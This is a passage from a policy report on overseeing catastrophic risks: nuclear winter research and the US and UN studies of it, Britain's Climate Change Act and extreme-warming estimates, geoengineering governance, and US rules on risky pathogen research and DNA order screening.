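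The science was careful, but the people who judged the risk were also building the bomb, and they worked in secret, so nobody outside the project could check the calculation or object to the test. In March 1946, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, complained about plans to explode a bomb under water. He thought the case for running even a slight risk of so great a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider, and he feared that the public would turn against science if it learned how thin the evidence was.

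LA-602 also examined only one route to catastrophe. Physicists could settle that question with a generous upper limit on the fusion rate because the forces involved were well understood. The effects of smoke are much harder to calculate.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the review that Congress ordered, traces how a nuclear winter would develop.

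1. *Fires.* The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. If there is enough fuel and the weather is right, separate fires can merge into a firestorm with a powerful column of rising air.
2. *Soot in the upper atmosphere.* Rain and settling clear smoke from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly. In the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, air mixes very little vertically, so soot can stay for years. Sunlight also warms the soot, which can carry it higher still.
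3. *Cooling.* The soot blocks sunlight. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and the oceans may stay cold for decades after the sky has cleared. Rainfall patterns change within about two weeks. Damage to the ozone layer lets in more ultraviolet light.
4. *Crop failure.* Cold, dark and dry conditions reduce harvests and kill livestock. Trade may break down just when countries most need to import food.

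Most of the deaths in a nuclear war would come after the explosions. Brian Toon, who studies nuclear winter, lectured at Stanford in October 2026. CISAC's announcement of the lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), gives hundreds of millions as the possible death toll from explosions in populated areas, and adds that environmental changes and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, close to everyone on Earth. If those proportions are right, an estimate that counts only deaths from the explosions misses about nine deaths in ten.

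### Why the estimates differ so much

According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, scientists mostly agree that a thick layer of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but disagree, mainly about how much soot would get there and how long it would last.

The amount of soot that rises high enough is roughly the product of five numbers: the area that burns, the fuel on each hectare, the share of the fuel that burns, the share of the burned fuel that becomes soot, and the share of the soot that rises high enough before rain removes it. Suppose, for illustration, that each number could be half or twice the best estimate. If all five were wrong in the same direction, the answer would be out by a factor of 32, and the highest and lowest possible answers would differ by a factor of about 1,000. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the answer would more typically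 be out by a factor of about five either way, which could still mean a famine rather than a poor harvest.

Each number is uncertain. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the Second World War, so those fires may be poor guides. A blast can blow out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that starts a larger fire, and researchers know little about how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. The ratio of black carbon to other carbon in the smoke affects how much sunlight the smoke absorbs and how high it rises. The amount of soot that rain would remove is a major unknown. Many earlier studies also assumed a height for the smoke instead of calculating it from the fire.

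The size of the war also matters. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than the world now has, and some assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal. The National Academies committee thought a country would more likely fire about half.

Additional soot may cause less cooling once the smoke is already thick, because little sunlight is left to block. The amount of soot may therefore matter less after an all-out war than after a regional one, where it could determine whether distant countries had enough to eat.

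### What Congress asked for and what it received

Congress asked for a study of the "non-fallout atmospheric effects" of plausible nuclear wars, from small regional exchanges to large ones between major powers. According to the National Academies, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the energy department that maintains American warheads, paid for the study. Committee members first used classified information to evaluate computer models of the smoke that nuclear explosions and fires would produce. They then reviewed the public science on everything from the choice of targets to the economic consequences.

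The study came out in June 2025, more than four years after the order. The committee set out four scenarios for future research, involving 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. But it ran no models of its own and did not connect any scenario to an outcome. Congress therefore received a detailed explanation of why estimates of the effects are uncertain, but no estimate of how far temperatures would fall or how many people would starve.

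The committee identified gaps at every stage, and its main finding was that researchers had done too little modelling and had not organised or tested it well enough.

| Stage | Gap | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| War | Unrealistic assumptions about numbers and targets | NNSA should bring experts together to write better scenarios |
| Fire | Little information about what would burn in cities | NNSA should coordinate agencies to improve maps of urban fuel |
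| Smoke | Uncertain composition, and models that leave out clouds and rain | Researchers should measure real fires and use more detailed models |
| Oceans | Reliance on a single model | Researchers should compare several models across a range of wars |
| Food and society | Few studies of sudden cooling, as opposed to gradual warming | Agencies should jointly study crops, livestock, trade and health |

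Above all, the committee wanted federal agencies to support projects in which several teams run the same cases through different models, as climate scientists have long done. This would show which differences in the results come from the models and which from the assumptions fed into them. However, the committee did not rank or sequence its recommendations, because the subject involves so many disciplines and agencies. Without that guidance, an agency with a small budget would not know where to begin, and an unwilling agency could wait for another to start.

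Two limits of the study matter for existential risk. Congress left out radioactive fallout, so even a complete answer would have covered only part of a nuclear war's effects. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee also advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". That is good advice for emergency planning and for correcting the exaggerated arsenals of older studies, but a law about extinction would also have to require study of extreme cases, including one in which both sides fire nearly all their nuclear weapons.

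### The UN panel

The General Assembly had already commissioned studies of nuclear war when Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new one in October 2024. The last of the earlier studies, published in 1988, confirmed that the climatic effects endangered all countries, including those far from the explosions. According to the United Nations' *In 79 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 24 Drafts*, Ireland argued that the UN had for some time lacked a public, global account of the effects based on research.

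The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the proposal by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. The Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) records the final vote on 24 December as 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions. France, Russia and Britain voted against it both times. The United States abstained in committee and did not vote in December. China was the only nuclear-armed state in favour, while India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. Several American allies, including Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan, voted in favour.

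Britain's ambassador, David Riley, gave its reasons in a speech to the committee, *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*. He argued that the world had recognised the consequences of nuclear war since at least the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, that a panel could not produce "new" evidence, and that the panel's objectives were vague. He also hoped that voluntary contributions would cover the cost. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists France among the countries that explained their votes, but not Russia.

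Other explanations are less flattering. Acheson (2024), in *Multilateralism, Not Militarism*, an editorial for a disarmament campaign, mentions reports that Britain and France lobbied NATO members to vote no, and concludes that they wanted to keep the facts from the public, which is a guess about their motives. China may also have voted out of self-interest. Diaz-Maurin (2024), in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war*, quotes the China specialist Tong Zhao, who thought the vote let China look more responsible than its rivals and might ease pressure on it to explain its growing arsenal.

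The National Academies found large gaps in knowledge at almost every step from the explosion to the harvest, so it is hard to argue that there was nothing new to learn, even though Riley was right that everyone already knows nuclear war would be horrible. An estimate of how a distant nuclear war would affect Britain's food imports might change that war's impact score in the national risk register.

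The panel's remit is broader than the American study's and includes radiation, public health and the world economy. It has 21 scientists, who serve in a personal capacity and cover seven fields, from nuclear physics to economics, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA). The Secretary-General appointed them from nominations by governments and a public call. Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist, chairs the panel, and Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, is deputy chair.

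Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reported that Tomonaga hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" and wanted countries to give up nuclear deterrence. The panel has not yet established that nuclear war would do this. Opponents could use the remark to dismiss even a careful report, so the panel will need to show how it reached its conclusions and where its members disagreed.

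Under the panel's plan, seven working groups review existing research and the full panel meets every three months. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments, scientists and campaigners in New York in April 2026, during a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The panel had another session scheduled in Geneva in September. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a November collection from Pugwash, a network of scientists concerned with disarmament, describes the work as still under way. The General Assembly expects the panel's report in 2027.

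### Who could make a defence ministry count the famine

Neither study obliges nuclear war planners to use its results. An earlier National Academies study, from 2023, found that the Pentagon's models of nuclear war concentrate on "prompt effects and military objectives" and so account for only some of the consequences. According to Diaz-Maurin, the study's committee called for a better understanding of fires, nuclear winter and the social and political consequences.

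The gap results partly from how governments divide the work. Military planners choose the targets and keep them secret. Weapons laboratories model explosions and fires, partly in secret. Climate scientists and crop specialists mostly work in universities and cannot see the plans, so they must guess which cities would burn. A planner can therefore report how many missile silos an attack would destroy without anyone asking how many people would starve in countries that took no part in the war.

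The UN cannot close this gap because the General Assembly cannot order member states to disclose their files. Its panel will have to rely on published research and whatever governments choose to give it.

The US Congress could do more by using its annual defence authorisation act to place a duty directly on the Secretary of Defense. Whenever the Department of Defense revised its main nuclear plans, it would have to estimate the deaths in every country from fire, fallout, cooling and famine, and report them to the armed services committees. Auditors with security clearance could check that it had used current science. Congress has already used one of these acts to order a study for which scientists needed classified information. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act would be a weak basis for the duty, because the Secretary of Homeland Security cannot compel the Department of Defense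 to respond.

Such a law would have to mention indirect deaths and foreigners, because a duty to report "the consequences" of an attack would let the department keep counting only what it counts now. The law should also require a range of estimates, with the assumptions behind each end, because a single official figure for famine deaths would hide the uncertainty about soot.

Secrecy makes this harder but does not rule it out. Scientists could publish a model that estimates soot, cooling and lost harvests from a list of explosions. Planners could then run their own plans through it in secret and give Congress only the totals. A rival might learn something from even the totals about how many cities were on the list, so the committees would probably have to keep some of the figures secret. The public would then have to trust a few legislators, and it is not clear that even they see such an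 estimate now.

The figures could also help planners choose between war plans in a way that knowing only that nuclear war is terrible does not. If most of the soot came from a few dozen urban targets, planners might drop those targets, use smaller weapons or hold more weapons in reserve.

Other countries would be harder to bind. A British prime minister could order the same calculation without a new law, but a successor could drop it just as easily. In Russia, China and North Korea, no independent legislature could impose the duty. The cooling would also depend on the weapons both sides used, so American planners would still have to guess what the other side would use.

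Studies of the effects of nuclear war also do not show how likely such a war is. RAND found a very wide range of estimates of that likelihood, and neither Congress nor the General Assembly asked its scientists to narrow the range.

### Whether publication would weaken deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on rivals believing that a country might use its weapons. Christopher Yeaw, of a research institute sponsored by US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, made this point to the National Academies committee in May 2023. He argued that if Russia and China concluded that the United States was too worried about the environmental effects ever to fire, it would look "self-deterred" and its threats would no longer restrain them.

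Alan Robock, a climatologist who has studied nuclear winter since the 1980s, told Diaz-Maurin that this amounted to saying the nuclear establishment had an interest in pretending. He thinks that if deterrence works only when leaders ignore what their weapons would do, the theory is flawed. Robock is not neutral, and hopes the UN report will persuade more countries to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons. His reply will not satisfy people who think deterrence has prevented a major war, since they could accept that it relies on a bluff and still want to keep it.

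Yeaw's argument has better answers. Rivals can already read decades of published research on nuclear winter, so an official estimate would reveal only that the US government took the risk seriously. The smoke would also cross borders. If a large nuclear attack would starve the attacker's own people, that applies to Russia as well as the United States, and a published estimate gives both governments another reason not to launch one. A threat to use one or a few weapons would stay about as believable, because a few fires would produce far less soot than a war between major powers.

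Yeaw's concern is strongest if only one side takes the estimates seriously. A Russian leader who dismissed nuclear winter as propaganda, but believed that the Americans feared it, might take more risks in a crisis. A low estimate could also be dangerous if it made a limited war look survivable. Both possibilities are reasons for a government to be careful about what it publishes and when. They do not justify keeping the estimate from the people who write the war plans, because a rival cannot exploit an estimate that stays secret.

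## Climate change: a statute with targets, an adviser and a duty to reply

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 limits the country's greenhouse gas emissions, creates an independent committee to check progress, and requires ministers to answer the committee in Parliament. Congress and the UN General Assembly, by contrast, ordered studies of nuclear war without obliging anyone to act on the results. British emissions fell by 42 per cent between 2008 and 2025. The Act has done less for adaptation (preparing for the warming that will happen anyway), and it barely addresses the small chance of extreme warming.

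### How the Act works

The Act's opening provision, *The target for 2050*, requires the Secretary of State to ensure that net emissions in 2050 are at least 100 per cent below their 1990 level. Forests and machines would then have to remove at least as much greenhouse gas as the country still emitted. Theresa May's government raised the target in 2019 from the original cut of 80 per cent.

Few ministers in office in 2008 could expect to still be there in 2050, so the *Climate Change Act 2008* also requires a carbon budget that caps total emissions for each five-year period, starting with 2008 to 2012. Ministers must set each budget about twelve years ahead, which gives industry time to plan and usually means that a later government has to meet the limit. Beament reports in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040* that the government announced the seventh budget, for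 2038 to 2042, ahead of a deadline at the end of June 2026. The 87% cut is measured from 1990 and matches the advice of the Climate Change Committee, the independent body that the Act set up.

The committee recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament on emissions every year and on adaptation every two years. It cannot make policy. Ministers may depart from its advice on the target or a budget, but they must publish their reasons. They must also reply to each yearly progress report, normally by mid-October. A minister can reply without agreeing, but Parliament and campaigners then have a written answer to compare with later events.

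Finally, the statute requires a risk assessment at least every five years. The committee publishes its advice, the government lays its own assessment before Parliament, and a national adaptation programme follows. The government's next assessment, its fourth, is due in 2027, according to Carbon Brief.

### What the courts will enforce

The Act sets no fine for missing a carbon budget. If emissions exceed one, ministers must tell Parliament how later cuts will make up the difference. They must also prepare policies they believe will meet the budgets, and report on them. Campaigners have twice persuaded the High Court that ministers had broken these duties.

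In July 2022 Mr Justice Holgate ruled against the government's Net Zero Strategy. Officials had calculated that the policies whose effects they could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for the sixth budget. But they had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute, and the minister had not told Parliament about the shortfall. The government published a new plan in March 2023. In May 2024 Mr Justice Sheldon ruled that this plan was also unlawful, because the minister had assumed that every policy would deliver in full, and the officials' information did not support that assumption. The government published a third plan in October 2025.

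The judges asked whether the minister had enough information to conclude that the policies would meet the carbon budget, but did not order any particular cut in emissions. They could ask this because the budget is a number. The Welsh duty to future generations gave the court in the Cymer Afan case no such figure to check. The adaptation half of the Climate Change Act has the same weakness, because it requires the government to set objectives but prescribes no figure. In October 2024 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the national adaptation programme.

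The court victory did not lead to a more ambitious plan. The Climate Change Committee's latest yearly report, *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), finds that the third plan projects slower emissions cuts from transport and buildings than the second. This is partly because the third plan is more realistic about how slowly heat pumps and other technologies had spread, and partly because policy is weaker.

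### Emissions since 2008

Britain's emissions, including its share of international aviation and shipping, fell from the equivalent of 697 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2008 to 407 million in 2025. The country met its first three carbon budgets and will very probably meet the fourth, which runs to the end of 2027.

Emissions fell by an average of about 6.6 million tonnes a year between 1990 and 2008, before the Act, and by about 17 million a year afterwards. This does not prove that the Act caused the faster fall, because renewable power also became much cheaper and high energy prices reduced demand. Electricity accounts for almost half of the fall since 2008, and Britain's last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024. Industrial emissions fell by 56 per cent, partly because factories closed or switched to less energy-intensive products, a trend that began before climate policy.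 Emissions from making Britain's imports changed little between 2008 and 2022, so Britain does not seem to have simply moved its emissions abroad.

The remaining cuts will be harder. Generating electricity now produces only 7 per cent of British emissions, so most further reductions have to come from cars, boilers, factories and farms. Britain has promised under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 68 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. The committee judges that the plans that are credible or carry only some risk would achieve a cut of 60 per cent. Britain would have to cut emissions almost twice as fast as it does now to keep its promise.

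A government can also obey the Act and still be off course for 2050. Ministers set the fourth and fifth carbon budgets when the long-term target was an 80 per cent cut in emissions, and nobody tightened them when the target rose to 100 per cent. The committee therefore says Britain needs to cut emissions by more than these budgets require. A legislature that raises a long-term target should revise the interim ones at the same time.

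Even if Britain met every target, it would do little to reduce the risk of extreme warming, because it produces less than 1 per cent of the world's emissions. Global emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry reached a record in 2025. The Act requires the government to control only Britain's emissions, so it does not solve the free-riding problem. The committee's best answer is that countries with shares below 1 per cent together produce more than a quarter of global emissions.

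### The weaker half of the Act

The committee published its latest advice on risk in May 2026. In the *Executive Summary* of the technical report behind it, Lowe, Harrison and colleagues assess 41 risks to Britain, from heat deaths to failures of food supply. They find that eight need critical action and another 19 need more action. Existing adaptation plans hardly change the severity of most of the risks. No risk has enough action under way across the whole country, though the previous assessment found some that did.

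Adaptation is harder to reduce to one number than emissions, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, while a flood wall in York and a cooler hospital ward in London have no common unit. The committee has now proposed measurable targets for separate problems, such as deaths from heat. In November 2026 the House of Commons Energy Security and Net Zero Committee said that the government needed a plan and legislation to catch up on adaptation.

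### The political challenge

The main parties agreed on the Act when Parliament passed it, but they no longer do. Henrys reports in *Tory plans to scrap Climate Change Act dubbed ‘desperate’ and ’embarrassing’* that the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, intends to replace the Act with a strategy for cheap and reliable energy. At the end of the summer of 2026, a Conservative MP was due to ask the Commons to abolish both the Act and the committee, but the party dropped the attempt the night before. Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP who attacks the idea in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, suggests that the reason may have been procedural, because the Conservative MP had just joined the opposition front bench. Reform UK also promises to reverse net zero policies.

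The Labour government supports the Act but has weakened some of the policies for meeting its targets. LondonLovesBusiness' *‘A bunch of waffling delegates’* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, recommitted Britain to the 2050 target at the UN climate summit in November and said that the old consensus on climate action had broken down. The Irish Times' *Cop out?* (2026) describes an October budget that took about £3 billion from the energy department, partly from subsidies for heat pumps and solar panels. Ministers were reportedly preparing to cut the requirement that 80 per cent of new cars be electric by 2030, although the committee had warned in June against further concessions on it. In a recent YouGov poll, only 17 per cent of people named the environment as a top issue, whereas in 2019 it had worried voters more than the economy did.

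The Act does not prevent any of this. Ministers can weaken the policies, but the budgets stay in place, so the next progress report will have to show a wider gap and ministers will have to respond to it. That makes retreat more visible and perhaps more embarrassing. A government that found this too embarrassing could repeal the Act by an ordinary vote in Parliament, and an election is due by 2029.

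### How likely is extreme warming?

RAND put the chance of more than 4°C of warming at under 1 per cent, while the Global Priorities Project cited about a 10 per cent chance of 6°C. These estimates do not necessarily contradict each other, because they describe different things, as the table shows. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives the more recent figures.

| Source | Emissions | Date | Warming and its chance |
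|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues (RAND) | None given in the summary | None given in the summary | Above 4°C: under 1% |
| Global Priorities Project | Medium-high path, as seen in the mid-2010s | Eventual, after the climate has settled | 6°C: about 10%; 10°C: about 3% |
| Hausfather | Policies of 2025 continue | 2100 | Above 4°C: slightly under 5% |
| Hausfather | Policies of 2025 continue | 2150 | Above 4°C: 25% |
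| Hausfather | Governments abandon current policies | 2100 | Above 4.4°C: 5% |

The 10 per cent figure comes from the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. They assumed that greenhouse gases would reach the equivalent of about 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, 2.5 times the pre-industrial level, and stay there. Eventual warming is roughly the warming from one doubling of carbon dioxide times the number of doublings. A 2.5-fold increase is 1.32 doublings, so 6°C of warming would require about 4.5°C per doubling. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gave a very likely range of 2 to 5°C per doubling. A value above 4.5°C is therefore improbable but possible, and the estimate is not absurd for that concentration.

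It is not a forecast for this century, because the oceans take centuries to warm fully. If people stopped emitting, concentrations would start to fall and, as Willis and colleagues note, temperatures would stabilise quickly. However, Wagner and Weitzman left out feedback loops, such as gases escaping from thawing permafrost, that could make the warming worse.

Hausfather used a simple climate model to run the scenarios that modellers will use for the next IPCC reports, with 841 settings that are all consistent with past warming. If governments keep the policies they had in 2025, the middle estimate for 2100 is 2.9°C of warming, and nine-tenths of the results lie between 2.2 and 3.9°C. Warming continues after that, and by 2150 a quarter of the results exceed 4°C. RAND's figure would be unsurprising for the 30 years that the American law covers, but it looks low for 2100 and much too low for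 2150. The scenarios' designers don't say how likely each scenario is, so nobody can turn Hausfather's results into one overall probability without guessing what governments will do.

None of these temperatures is a known threshold for extinction. The Global Priorities Project thought that warming of about 7°C might cause enough conflict to threaten humanity indirectly, and that 11 to 12°C would make most of the planet uninhabitable. It also thought people might adapt even then, because such changes would take so long.

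### What the British assessment leaves out

The committee's advisers used two scenarios, and the higher one ends in 2100 with 4°C of warming. On Hausfather's figures for current policies, there is about a 5 per cent chance of more warming than that this century. The scenarios leave out that possibility and everything after 2100, when much of the danger would come. Lowe and colleagues say they cannot rule out tipping points, such as a major change in the Atlantic currents that warm Europe, but they give their most urgent ratings only to risks that become serious by the 2050s.

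Their scale, like the national risk register's, has a ceiling. Its top category, "Very High", which they added for this assessment, starts at thousands of deaths or billions of pounds of damage a year.

*High-Impact Low-Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK* (Arnell, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes six physically plausible climate scenarios beyond the usual range. In one, the Atlantic circulation collapses and Britain is 5 to 6°C colder by 2050 than it would otherwise have been. In another, rapid melting of ice sheets raises the sea around Britain by up to 2.2 metres by 2100. The researchers give no probabilities because the uncertainty is too great. Engineers can still use the scenarios to test whether a reservoir or power station would cope, and the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology (2026) is already applying them to river flows.

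The scenarios cover only changes in Britain's own weather, so they would not show what would happen if harvests failed in the countries that supply its food. The Act also does not require ministers to consider these scenarios. It requires an assessment of the risks to the United Kingdom from climate change, but lets the assessors choose which scenarios to use. Parliament could require at least one scenario to lie beyond the range that scientists consider likely.

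### Do scientists neglect the worst cases?

*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and ten colleagues, argued that climate science has paid too little attention to catastrophe. It cited analyses of the wording of IPCC reports that found that warming of 3°C or more received less coverage than its likelihood warranted, and that the emphasis had shifted over time towards 2°C and below. It also said that few studies examined how one failure might lead to another, as when a drought raises food prices and the shortage brings down a government.

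"Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper, proposed research on four questions: whether climate change could cause a mass extinction, how it could kill very large numbers of people, how fragile societies are, and how to combine the answers with evidence on other global dangers. According to ScienceBlog, it urged scientists to study outcomes ranging from the loss of a tenth of humanity to extinction, and it called for an IPCC special report on the subject. The IPCC chose cities as the topic of its only special report this cycle, though it also planned a chapter on abrupt changes and unlikely events with severe effects.

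Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers had, if anything, studied extreme futures too much. Thousands of papers used a scenario in which the world burned coal on a scale that no longer seemed plausible. The three also warned that apocalyptic forecasts can encourage harsh policies, as fears of overpopulation did in the 1970s.

The new scenarios support their first point. The highest emissions path now leads to a middle estimate of 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.7°C for its predecessor in the same model. But predicting crop yields under an extreme emissions path is not the same as studying whether states would collapse, which was a large part of what Kemp and colleagues wanted. Moderate emissions can also cause extreme warming if the climate proves unusually sensitive. Both sides may be right about different parts of the research.

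Economists and actuaries disagree just as widely about the damage. A 2023 analysis on the website of What We Owe the Future, a book on the ethics of the long term, projects that average incomes will rise by several hundred per cent this century despite climate change. The models it relies on add up the damage to separate sectors of the economy and are poorly suited to judging a general breakdown. The analysis also stresses that poorer people would suffer most.

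*Planetary Solvency*, published in January 2025 by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries with scientists at the University of Exeter, warned that the world economy could lose half its output between 2070 and 2090. The actuaries borrowed their method from insurance, where a company must show that it could survive a very bad year, and wanted governments to examine the Earth's capacity to support society in the same way. The most extreme category on their scale combines at least 3°C of warming by 2050 with more than four billion deaths. They defined this category rather than deriving it from a model, and Hausfather's current-policies path does not reach 3°C until about 2110. The scale is still useful because it separates thousands of deaths from billions.

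### Who would have to assess geoengineering

The 2014 proposals also named geoengineering, one form of which the British system already covers. Carbon dioxide that machines remove from the air counts towards the legal target, so the Climate Change Committee examines these removals. The government's plan relies on engineered removals for 17 per cent of its emissions cuts from 2031 to 2037, and the committee complains that the plan does not explain how to achieve those removals.

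Reflecting sunlight is more dangerous and has less oversight. It removes no greenhouse gas and does not count towards the target, so the committee has no specific duty to examine it. In 2017 the Global Priorities Project found no treaty designed to govern research or deployment. The Convention on Biological Diversity seemed a poor substitute because it deals only with threats to biodiversity and the United States has not joined it. The convention's members have asked governments to hold back from large schemes, but the request is not binding. No international body is known to have a duty to assess a deployment before it begins.

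American law goes slightly further. A 1971 law requires anyone who tries to modify the weather to report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but does not require the agency to judge whether the activity is safe. The federal government would normally need an environmental review before releasing particles, but a private company acting without federal money or a federal permit might not.

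Since the start of 2025, money and prohibitions have arrived faster than any duty to assess:

- In Britain, the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a programme of about £57 million in May 2025, including small outdoor experiments. It requires a published environmental assessment before each one. That is a funder's condition, which would not bind a private company or another country.
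- In the United States, Florida banned the release of substances intended to alter the weather, the climate or sunlight, as Tennessee had done in 2024.
- Stardust, an American-Israeli company developing reflective particles, raised $60 million in October 2025.

A ban in Florida cannot stop a geoengineering release over the Pacific. Britain could not veto another government's release either, but it could estimate the consequences. In one of Arnell and colleagues' scenarios, air pollution that reflects sunlight disappears faster than expected, and Britain warms by up to an extra 0.75°C by 2040. The sudden end of a large geoengineering scheme would cause warming in the same way, and could be much worse. Ministers could add that possibility to the risk assessment due in 2027 without changing the law.

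## Synthetic biology: oversight through research funding and DNA orders

Governments supervise dangerous biological research mainly by attaching conditions to public grants, which usually do not bind scientists with private money. They can also exercise control when researchers order synthetic DNA, which many buy from specialist suppliers. The 2014 brief asked for a public body to oversee state-funded research in the most dangerous fields. The United States has since replaced its rules repeatedly, but has not clearly made anyone responsible for spotting new kinds of biological danger. Scientists themselves had to raise the alarm about one new danger, mirror bacteria.

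### From bird flu to the 2017 framework

In 2011 scientists announced that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals. Research that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, as this did, is called gain-of-function research. The scientists wanted to learn which natural changes might start a pandemic, but critics feared that the altered virus could escape or that somebody could copy it. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that bird flu researchers voluntarily stopped work until January 2013, and that the government published new rules a month later.

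Confidence fell further in 2014, when staff found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a government laboratory. That autumn the government stopped funding experiments that were expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects.

The health department replaced the pause with a review procedure in 2017. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes how it worked:

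1. The funding agency looked for proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This means a germ that could spread uncontrollably and kill many people, and that somebody has made more transmissible or more harmful.
2. It referred them to a review group drawn from the whole department.
3. The group weighed the risks against the benefits, asked whether a safer method would answer the same question, and judged whether the laboratory could do the work safely.
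4. The group made a recommendation, which the funding agency could reject.

By September 2022 the group had reviewed only three proposals, two of them for projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted. It was willing to accept the third with extra safeguards, but NIH funded a revised version that avoided the risky work. Three reviews in nearly five years could mean that such experiments are rare, or that the funder referred too few of them. GAO could not rule out the second explanation, because the department had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain.

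### A funder that judges its own grants

All three referrals came from NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The institute's mission is to support research on infectious disease, and it refers a proposal only when it is already considering funding it. Under the 2017 framework, it also decided whether a proposal needed outside review and whether to follow the reviewers' advice. Even honest staff could underestimate the danger of a project they admired.

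GAO holds that an overseer should be structurally separate from the bodies it oversees, but did not count a lack of independence among the framework's main failings. The institute had sensibly set up an internal committee to decide on referrals and told staff to refer doubtful cases, though it could presumably have dropped both precautions. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in nuclear power by abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors, and making a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for regulation. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), two bills introduced in March 2025 would create an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk biological research.

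The framework also covered only research that the health department funded, although the government's biosecurity advisers had recommended in 2016 finding ways to oversee such work whoever paid for it. The Federal Select Agent Program does extend to private laboratories, and requires anyone who holds a listed pathogen to register and accept inspections. However, it doesn't cover a pathogen until officials list it. They were reluctant to add even the virus that causes covid, because the reporting and inspection rules would have burdened hospitals and testing laboratories during the pandemic, and the law lets officials waive those rules for no more than 60 days.

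### The ban of 2026

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described it as covering more experiments than before but fewer than a 2023 proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted how little the public would learn about the risky projects.

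On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement policy and a suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH suspended projects in June. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines for the new rules had passed without any being issued. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026.

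It forbids federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. A single government-wide body must review work that might produce such an outcome. Researchers must declare whether their proposals fall into either class, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

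The new body reduces the conflict of interest, because its members must have no stake in the research and it does not belong to one funder. But the funding agencies jointly set it up, and it still only makes recommendations to them. The gap for private work is also smaller, because a university that receives federal money must now report any privately funded research of this kind to its main federal funder every year. But a company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and according to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require legislation.

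The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' guidance to research institutions by 17 November, but there was no public sign of the guidance by early December. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place, so for now the United States controls this research mainly by withholding funding. NIH is separately revising its laboratory safety guidelines, which are nearly 50 years old. NIH's draft *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them from genetically modified material to all biohazards.

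### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Many experiments begin with an order for DNA made to a chosen sequence. Before shipping, a supplier that screens its orders uses software to compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and its staff look into the customer. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the customer should have a legitimate need for the material and belong to a legitimate institution with legal standing and a plausible reason to use synthetic DNA. If either check raises a concern, the supplier investigates further and may refuse the order.

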